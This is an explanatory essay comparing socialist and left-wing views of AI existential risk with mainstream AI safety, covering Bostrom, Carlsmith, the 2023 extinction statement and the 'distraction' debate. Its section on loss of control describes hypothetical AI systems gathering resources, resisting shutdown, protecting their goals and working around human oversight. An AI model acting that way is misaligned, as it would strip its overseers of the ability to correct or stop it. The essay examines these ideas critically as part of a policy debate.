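# Left-wing perspectives on AI existential risk, compared with mainstream AI safety

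## What each side means by existential risk, and who the sides are

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the idea from the early 2000s on, and much of the research field of AI safety grew up around it. Most socialists, trade unionists and left-leaning critics of technology took notice only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they disagree about it. Some regard the fear as a distraction or a sales pitch, while others share it and attribute the danger to the companies that own the technology and the competition that drives them.

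### Bostrom's definition

The term "existential risk" owes its current meaning to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is "endurable" if the victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them beyond recovery. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

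The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore classed a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, as endurable global risks, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. A tyranny that could never end would be an existential risk. In one of his scenarios, a small group controls the first superintelligence (an AI system that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks), chooses its goals to suit themselves, and forms a repressive world government. This would count as an existential disaster even if nobody died.

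Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided existential risks into four classes. Humanity might go extinct. It might survive but stagnate, never developing the technology it is capable of. It might develop that technology in a way that is irreparably bad, or develop it well and later ruin its prospects. He remarked that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction.

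Permanent rule by the owners of AI is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so socialists can use the definition to support their own concerns. But the definition also covers permanent technological stagnation. His 2002 examples include an ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and permanently stops progress, an outcome many greens would call a success.

He ranks these risks above others because of how many future lives are at stake. Suppose a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. That makes at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. This assumes that value adds up across lives and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future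 is a key moral priority, rests on this kind of reasoning and has critics on the left. Worry about AI does not depend on longtermism, because someone who expects a catastrophe within the lifetime of people now living has reason enough to care without counting future generations.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk needlessly high and consigned mass violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class of risk. This is a fair description of his ranking, since his own example of a merely local disaster is the annihilation of several Native American nations. But the chapter goes too far when it treats every disaster short of extinction as outside his definition, because he lists several existential disasters that leave survivors.

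*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a guide to disagreements among people who work on AI's risks, also notes that researchers on present social harms use "existential" more broadly, to include threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Bostrom's grid includes those harms as personal or local terminal risks, but he does not call them existential. Two people arguing over whether AI poses an existential risk may therefore be talking about different populations.

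### How people might lose control

The standard argument for the danger runs in four steps.

1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform people at the work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. The goals those systems pursue will not reliably be the goals their designers intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so capable systems will tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever their goals are.
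4. People who try to correct such a system will face an opponent more capable than they are, and may lose control of it permanently.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied the theory behind the middle of this chain. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence need not be wise or kind, and its only final goal could be to calculate the decimals of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will still pursue some of the same means: their own survival, protection of their goals from alteration, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A system built to calculate pi would have a use for the matter and energy that people need, and a reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

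Both theses are weaker than their popular versions. Orthogonality is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom said in a footnote that it does not settle how hard it would be to give a machine one goal or another. It implies that a machine could have bad goals. To conclude that one probably will, we must also assume that present methods of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend) are unreliable. Convergence depends on an agent's circumstances. Bostrom allowed that an agent without an easy way to expand, or one constrained by rivals of similar strength, might not find it worthwhile to accumulate resources.

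In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period to 2070, each of which can be given a probability. The premises are that (1) it will become practical and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and that understand how power works; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the unsafe ones, once in use, will seize power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) these seizures will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

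Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones held, then multiplied the six probabilities. He arrived at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised the figure to over 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the estimate highly unstable, and small changes to the inputs can indeed double it. Raising every premise from 61 to 69 per cent would raise the overall probability from roughly 5 per cent to almost 11.

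Carlsmith also acknowledged weaknesses in the argument. Writers in the field often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith answered that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, people design and train AI, whereas chimpanzees had no hand in steering human evolution. He thought AI still differs from other dangerous technology despite these objections, because a capable system with the wrong objectives would be trying to spread, while nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up.

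The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need the relevant capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. The report found early signs of these capabilities in existing systems, but not at the level required, and found that experts disagreed about how likely the scenarios were. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated August 2026, similarly concludes that systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about components of the danger, but finds no evidence yet that current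 systems could cause a full loss of control.

Such findings may not be comparable, because papers define loss of control differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as beginning when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. This threshold is much lower, and a merely erratic system could meet it. Under either definition, loss of control is an existential risk only if it is also permanent and affects everyone.

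The same review adopts a distinction from Bengio's 2025 report that matters for the left. In active loss of control, AI systems work around or against human oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it, or because their competitors are doing the same and they would fall behind if they held back. Passive loss of control comes mostly from competition and doesn't require AI systems to resist human control, so a socialist could accept this version while doubting nearly everything in Bostrom's account of superintelligent goals.

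People can also do the damage on purpose. Bostrom's 2002 list included a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" who engineers a virus with long latency and high mortality, and the worry today is that an AI system could supply expertise such a person lacks. The 2026 international report treats malicious use as a separate category. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the policy institute IISD (International Institute for Sustainable Development), summarises that category as ranging from crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons risks. Aligning a system to its user's wishes doesn't protect against a malicious user, or against a small group with an obedient superintelligence, because the system would help them do what they want.

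### Mainstream AI safety and the statement of May 2023

Mainstream AI safety consists of the researchers, funders, institutes and company teams who treat loss of control and misuse as the central dangers of advanced AI. Much of its early money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Carlsmith wrote his study at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The institutes include Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ safety teams, and left-wing critics often point out that much of the field therefore works for the companies building the technology it considers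 dangerous.

The field's best-known public act is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it. So did the chief executives of the three leading AI companies of the day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. The New York Times reported in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed on the day of release.

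Some signatories came from outside computing and from left of center, including the climate writer and campaigner Bill McKibben, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and the climate scientist Alan Robock. They could sign easily because the sentence includes no cause, mechanism or remedy, and so commits them to very little. It also mentions only extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition and leaves out the permanent oligarchy that a socialist might fear most. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, also mentioned more immediate risks, including misinformation and malicious use, but newspapers around the world carried the sentence about extinction.

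### The strands of the left

*The Superintelligent Will* discusses the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, Bostrom wrote, but the handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose them, because a gain from one person's standpoint can be a loss from another's. This idea is close to the starting point for the left, though Bostrom raised it only as an aside about what "better technology" means.

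Social democrats accept private business and try to govern it through law, taxation, public services and collective bargaining. When a new machine is introduced, they ask what rules its owner must follow and how the gains are shared. Germany, for instance, gives elected works councils a legal say when an employer brings in equipment to monitor staff. Democratic socialists go further and want workers or the public to own large enterprises, which they aim to achieve through elections.

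Marxists also treat ownership as central, and they explain why owners behave as they do. Karl Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that machinery by itself shortens labour, but lengthens the working day when capitalists control it. He blamed competition, because even well-meaning owners lose out to competitors if they don't get as much as they can from their machines and workers. Marxists have never agreed on whether to take over the existing machines or build different ones.

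Anarchists object to hierarchy in general, including the state's, so they are as suspicious of a government ministry with a powerful AI system as of a company with one. This puts them at odds with many socialists over nationalisation. Trade unions tend to leave such matters to others and ask how AI will affect workers' pace, monitoring, training, pay and job security. People in all these groups, and especially critics of racism, policing and colonial history, ask who gets hurt, since the people a technology harms are rarely the ones who chose it.

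These traditions share an assumption they seldom state because it seems obvious to them: a machine is a tool, and the people who control it are responsible for any harm it does. According to the loss-of-control argument, this assumption fails for sufficiently advanced AI because the system itself would plan and act, even against its owner's wishes. Earlier machines such as the power loom never raised that possibility. Much of the impatience on both sides comes from this disagreement. To a Marxist, fear of the machine's own intentions looks like a way of excusing its owners, while someone convinced by Carlsmith thinks ownership is beside the point if nobody can steer the system. Whether future AI will be more like a loom or an agent is partly an empirical question that theory alone cannot settle.

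### Why AI ethics is a separate group

The field of AI ethics has a different agenda from the left, though newspapers often present the dispute as AI safety against AI ethics and treat AI ethics as the left's side. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the present harms of AI, including discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. It shares people and sympathies with the left, and many of its members are socialists.

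Software that sets shifts and targets in a warehouse illustrates the difference. A researcher in AI ethics might test whether it gives women or migrants worse shifts. A union would want to bargain over the targets, and a socialist would ask who keeps the profit from the faster work. The company could pass the fairness test without bargaining over the targets or changing who keeps the profit.

Estrada (2020), a philosopher working in AI ethics, criticised his own field in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*. He borrowed the term "ideal theory" from the philosopher Charles Mills, who used it for reasoning about an idealised society in ways that obscure the actual one. Estrada argued that researchers from different disciplines can readily agree that fairness is a virtue, and then spend their time comparing many models of it. He wrote that the field had made some progress in acknowledging racism and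 other forms of oppression but had "struggled to face up to capitalism itself", and that it paid far more attention to police use of AI than to the labour conditions behind the industry's profits. Technology workers had made sacrifices to organise against their employers for years, but ethicists rarely took up their cause. Estrada thought this was partly because industry leaders funded the field's conferences, and few people criticise those who fund them.

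Estrada's paper is a short workshop contribution that counts no articles and surveys no researchers, and he himself named several influential books in the field that deal directly with actual injustice. In 2024, Bristow and colleagues listed the mistreatment of workers and imbalances of power among the concerns that people commonly associate with AI ethics, so his complaint may describe the field in 2020 better than the field since. The complaint still shows that left-wing criticism and AI ethics are distinct, because a left-wing critic could hardly accuse AI ethics of avoiding capitalism if they were the same. Estrada was also unsympathetic to the safety camp, and counted it as a sign of maturity that his field had got over its "early awkward obsession with superintelligence scenarios".

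Bristow and colleagues argue that people in AI ethics and alignment researchers disagree most deeply about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Alignment researchers generally expect it to become possible if development continues, while people in AI ethics consider it negligible or impossible in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers also tend to prioritise protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas people in AI ethics tend to prioritise those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Both the political left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

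### Rejecting the risk, or accepting it with a different cause

Left-wing writers who reject the risk do so on several grounds, often more than one at a time. They hold that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, and that it serves AI companies by advertising the power of their products and inviting rules that suit large firms. Some argue that language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, lack the intelligence that the loss-of-control argument requires. Others see the concern as part of an ideology of the wealthy, for which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL. Only the objection about language models contradicts a step in the loss-of-control argument. The others could be true whether or not the danger is real.

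The other response is to accept the risk but explain it differently. On this view, firms would release a system they did not understand because they must beat their rivals and satisfy investors. The journalist Garrison Lovely has made a similar argument in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, and Senator Bernie Sanders has raised the concern in Congress. Some who share this concern about firms think concentrated control of AI would be a catastrophe even if the systems obeyed. Others focus on workers, whose ability to refuse to cooperate has slowed employers and governments before and would weaken if machines could do their jobs.

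Socialists who accept the risk are closer to mainstream AI safety than the rhetoric on either side suggests. One of Carlsmith's six premises is that there are strong incentives to build dangerous systems, and he treated competition and harms to outsiders as key factors in decisions to deploy them. The two groups disagree about how fundamental these economic causes are. Bostrom's theses about goals contain nothing about ownership, and a public laboratory that could not control its system's goals would be in the same position as a private one. A socialist who accepts the risk has to answer that the public laboratory would be freer to wait until it could control them, because it would have no investors to satisfy and perhaps no rival to beat.

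## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms

One of the most common left-wing objections to AI safety is that fear of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Critics argue that attention and political effort are limited, and that talk of extinction competes for them with talk of discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. They conclude that the more people talk about extinction, the less anyone does about those harms.

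The conclusion also holds only if attention is more or less fixed, so that talk of extinction doesn't bring new people and money to the subject of AI. The attention it takes must also come from present harms rather than something unrelated. An hour that a senator spends on rogue AI might replace an hour on farm subsidies rather than one on biased hiring software.

The weaker version of the argument is that the danger of extinction may be real but gets too large a share of attention, while the stronger version is that the danger is imaginary, so any attention to it is wasted. The stronger version needs separate evidence about what AI can do, and critics often move between the two.

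### Where the complaint came from

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the letter's questions about whether we should "automate away all the jobs" and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter therefore raised concerns beyond extinction, though it treated job loss as still to come.

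The letter cited a 2021 paper on the harms of language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four published a joint reply on 31 March through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, and with its claim that "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" steered the discussion towards imagined risks, and they called it dangerous "to distract ourselves" with fantasies of utopia or apocalypse. They also thought such language misplaced the blame, because people who see the machine as the agent stop holding its builders to account. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right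 now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces the complaint back to a 2016 Nature article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study that came out before ChatGPT, also worried that stories about superintelligence, however important, might distract from pressing issues. After the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, the complaint spread well beyond the left. That June, Nature ran an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though it added that nobody could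 rule out catastrophic risks.

### The harms the critics put first

DAIR named three kinds of harm that the pause letter left out. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to make products that enrich a few. Synthetic media reproduce prejudice and make information less reliable. A few people are gaining power over the technology, which deepens inequality. DAIR identified those harmed as immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies take without paying, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills. DAIR wanted these people to have a say in the debate.

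Garrison Lovely's Jacobin essay *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that AI ethics researchers expect racial discrimination in sentencing and lending to intensify and more workplaces to resemble an Amazon warehouse. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), begin with the power of the large technology firms. They argue that a profit ethos blinds people to algorithmic bias and labour exploitation, and that the remedy is to work with the communities affected. The essay on the United Nations compact says misinformation had already damaged politics in poorer countries before language models arrived. It accuses wealthy parties in the North of trying to minimise future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering.

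The critics call these harms urgent because they are certain, since they are already happening, and because they fall on people with little power to refuse. They also argue that those responsible can be identified, so a legislature can act now, without waiting for alignment to be solved, by making companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the first concern should be suffering we know to be possible with technology that exists or soon will. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making, adds in a position paper that very large hypothetical numbers draw attention away from immediate effects that are harder to count.

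*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, accepts that progress in 2023 may have raised the chance of a rogue AI. But it argues that human misuse deserves attention first, because a reckless or malicious person with an AI system could do anything a rogue AI could, much earlier. This is the weaker form of the distraction argument, and it is compatible with most of what AI safety researchers believe.

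The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticised the Nature editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and Price offered this as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from AI, over 10 per cent by 2070, is about a million times higher, though the comparison is rough. Price concluded that anyone who dismisses the danger carries a heavy burden of proof, and that Nature's editors had not met it.

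We can use his rule to decide when we may ignore a risk altogether, but not how a government with a fixed budget should divide its money between a possible catastrophe and a harm that is certainly occurring. Price's advice was to work on both kinds of risk together, since the same institutions will have to regulate both. That answers the stronger form of the distraction argument but not the weaker one.

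### Does extinction talk cause the distraction?

The most careful philosophical treatment is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews, and give it a more elaborate form than the one above. Their first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
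2. It lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies frame the discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to aim their laws at future systems.

The second premise is that if extinction talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

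Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this better than extinction talk does, because it attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. Business leaders have dominated policy discussions in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where companies did so while playing down their risks.

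On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues accept that abstract talk of future systems could distract if companies used it to play down current harms. Whether companies profit from such talk is a separate question from whether it distracts.

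The fourth effect matters most to people who want legislation. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes from the largest models. One of his reasons for the veto was that the bill did not cover smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In these cases, at least, discussion of extinction did not hinder measures against present harms.

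Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum. They cite Google searches and the continued funding of AI ethics organisations as signs that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. They concede that some distraction is possible, because the two concerns can call for different work. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, which may do nothing to stop a capable system from escaping control.

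The analysis is stronger on logic than on evidence. It shows that critics have not established the causal claims, but it supports its own claims mostly with single examples, like the Google case. Steady interest in AI ethics doesn't show how much interest there would have been without the extinction debate. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but a left-wing critic would hardly accept the analysis as neutral. The analysis also reconstructs the distraction argument in a needlessly weak form, since the simple point about limited attention doesn't depend on hype, self-regulation or corporate framing.

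The details of the laws offer better evidence of distraction. *Can Humanity Survive AI* notes that the safety-testing disclosures in Biden's order applied only to models that were probably larger than any that companies had trained by then. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a think tank in the safety camp, said he would like some regulation of today's most capable models too, but thought it much more politically viable to impose requirements on systems that did not yet exist. This is close to what the critics fear, because politicians can satisfy a demand for AI regulation with rules that no company yet has to follow, and companies then have little reason to object.

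### The climate analogy

People who worry about extinction often reply that campaigning against global warming doesn't distract from oil spills and dirty air. Swoboda and colleagues use a similar argument to defend the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. They argue that climate summits also put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution, because international meetings exist to deal with global problems. The declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit also recognised existing harms.

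The climate analogy works best where one cause produces both kinds of harm. Burning less coal reduces soot as well as carbon dioxide, so climate policy helps a child with asthma immediately. Some AI policies would work the same way. A law that made developers liable for damage would cover both discriminatory and dangerous systems, and an independent inspector could test for both problems. But much of the safety field's effort goes into technical research on making systems do what their developers intend. That research is more like building sea walls, which may be necessary but don't reduce soot. A warehouse worker gains nothing if the system setting her targets follows her employer's instructions more reliably.

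### Public concern

The distraction argument is partly a claim about psychology, which experiments can test. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

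Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them uniform. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

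The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the results for those ratings. The last column gives the p-value corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

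| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
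| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results suggests that extinction talk distracts from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by almost half a point out of ten, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study, which had a larger sample, did not reproduce it. The only clear effect in the table is in the opposite direction. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whatever they had read.

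This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job loss, but weaker evidence against the argument as a whole. People can rate every harm on a list highly, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The first two experiments also included rankings and a petition, but the published results concentrate on the separate ratings. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with months of news coverage. Most importantly, DAIR and the other critics were worried about the decisions of regulators, funders and journalists, which the experiments didn't measure.

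The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes was more careful when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. In the safety camp, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and treated the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

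A later study suggests that talk of extinction competes poorly for public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If the study is right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about the harms the left emphasises.

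### Money and staff

The AI ethics researcher Deborah Raji told Jacobin that much of the animosity comes from one side having "way more money and power", which lets it push its agenda more directly. Bristow and colleagues report similar complaints that the safety camp has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. They note that some in that camp dispute whether any imbalance exists.

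Raji's claim about money is plausible, but the available figures don't prove it. By one estimate in Lovely's Jacobin essay, AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, four times as much as in 2020. Lovely found no equivalent figure for AI ethics. An estimate from September 2022 counted about 400 full-time safety researchers, and the main AI ethics conference had fewer than 900 participants in 2023. Conference attendance doesn't measure the size of a workforce, so these figures don't show which field was larger. Lovely's figures are also several years old now, and he has disclosed a past grant from an effective altruist fund for work at another publication.

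Even if she is right, AI safety didn't necessarily take money from AI ethics. Much of the safety money came from donors who wanted to prevent catastrophes, and if they hadn't funded AI safety, they would probably have funded work on pandemics or global health. Safety is more likely to take money from ethics where one budget covers both, as in a university department or a government institute.

Several large companies cut their AI ethics teams in the early 2020s, but they don't appear to have moved the money to existential risk, which they seem to have neglected too. A Google researcher told Jacobin that colleagues didn't discuss long-term risk at the office, and Google DeepMind's ethics board, which included a prominent researcher on existential risk, met only once, in 2015.

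Both groups also have little money compared with the industry, and a socialist might reasonably conclude that they are arguing over small sums. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $600 billion between 2020 and 2022. In the first quarter of 2023 alone, companies and other interests spent roughly $94 million on AI lobbying in the United States, about two-thirds of what the safety groups received in all of 2022.

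Some of the resentment is about dismissive attitudes more than money. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that some people working on long-term policy "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. When CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton why he had not supported Gebru after Google forced her out, he replied that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as his own. These remarks help explain why people working on present harms expected extinction talk to reduce action on those harms, though neither remark shows that it did.

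### Shared aims, and the left since 2023

The two camps already support some of the same policies. Gebru and GovAI have both called for stronger protection for whistleblowers in AI companies. Joy Buolamwini, who is known for exposing racial bias in face recognition, backs the campaign against autonomous weapons, and the Future of Life Institute has gathered signatures for a ban on offensive ones. Bristow and colleagues list joint open letters on including general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, restricting non-consensual deepfakes, and legally protecting independent researchers who test AI systems. They also suggest that governments give each concern its own team within one institution, so that work on both can begin without first settling which should take priority. That would help only if each team had a protected budget, since otherwise the teams would compete for money within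 the institution.

The distraction argument was more typical of the left in 2023 than in 2026. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Jacobin wrote that he had killed the country's most important AI safety bill under pressure from the technology industry. *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, covers bias, surveillance, autonomous weapons, engineered viruses and loss of control. In it, the magazine's editor, Nathan J. Robinson, argues that even sceptics about AI's abilities have to concede that it poses enormous risks. By 2026 left-wing politicians, including Bernie Sanders, were addressing present and catastrophic harms in the same bills.

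However, most of the magazine evidence comes from one person, Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin essay and was Robinson's guest. It shows that socialist editors are willing to publish the case, but is weaker evidence of what their readers or the unions think. A bill that covers both kinds of harm also doesn't address some of the reasons that critics who replied to the pause letter had for doubting the danger. But it makes distraction easier to detect, because anyone can check which provisions its sponsors give up to pass it.

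## The argument that extinction talk serves the AI companies

Critics who say that extinction talk distracts from present harms often add that AI companies want that distraction. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Jacobin that she saw narratives about existential risk as "really a play to take all the air out of the room", so that nothing meaningful would happen now. Yann LeCun of Meta claimed to agree, so the suspicion extends well beyond the left.

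Critics who make this argument usually claim that warnings of extinction advertise the power of a company's product, encourage governments to write rules that only large firms can afford to follow (a form of regulatory capture), and make company insiders the experts whom governments consult. A company could gain in one of these ways while losing in another, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Warnings as advertising

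In 2021, before ChatGPT, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's picture of an all-powerful technology but replaces the promises with threats. He was writing mostly about academics and journalists. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, make a similar charge against AI company executives. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which newspapers and politicians inflate a minor incident into a threat to society and blame a group of outsiders. They argue that the panic about AI is unusual because the people giving the warnings also run the companies that make the product. In their view, saying that a technology can destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power", and with it the product's market value. They think protesters who treat AI as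 a single menacing force repeat the companies' message.

If this argument is right, companies should warn of extinction most when they need money or customers, investors should respond to the warnings, and competitors should copy the tactic.

Some of the evidence is consistent with this argument. In February 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea that advanced AI could kill everyone, had done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as good as humans at almost any intellectual task. Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get early funding and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Garrison Lovely's explanation in Jacobin is that many readers, including Altman, absorbed Yudkowsky's argument that AGI would be the most important thing ever but paid less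 attention to what he said about surviving it.

In a more recent example, Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models were now tools of "global and national strategic consequence". A defence ministry could read that as a warning about the model or as advertising for it.

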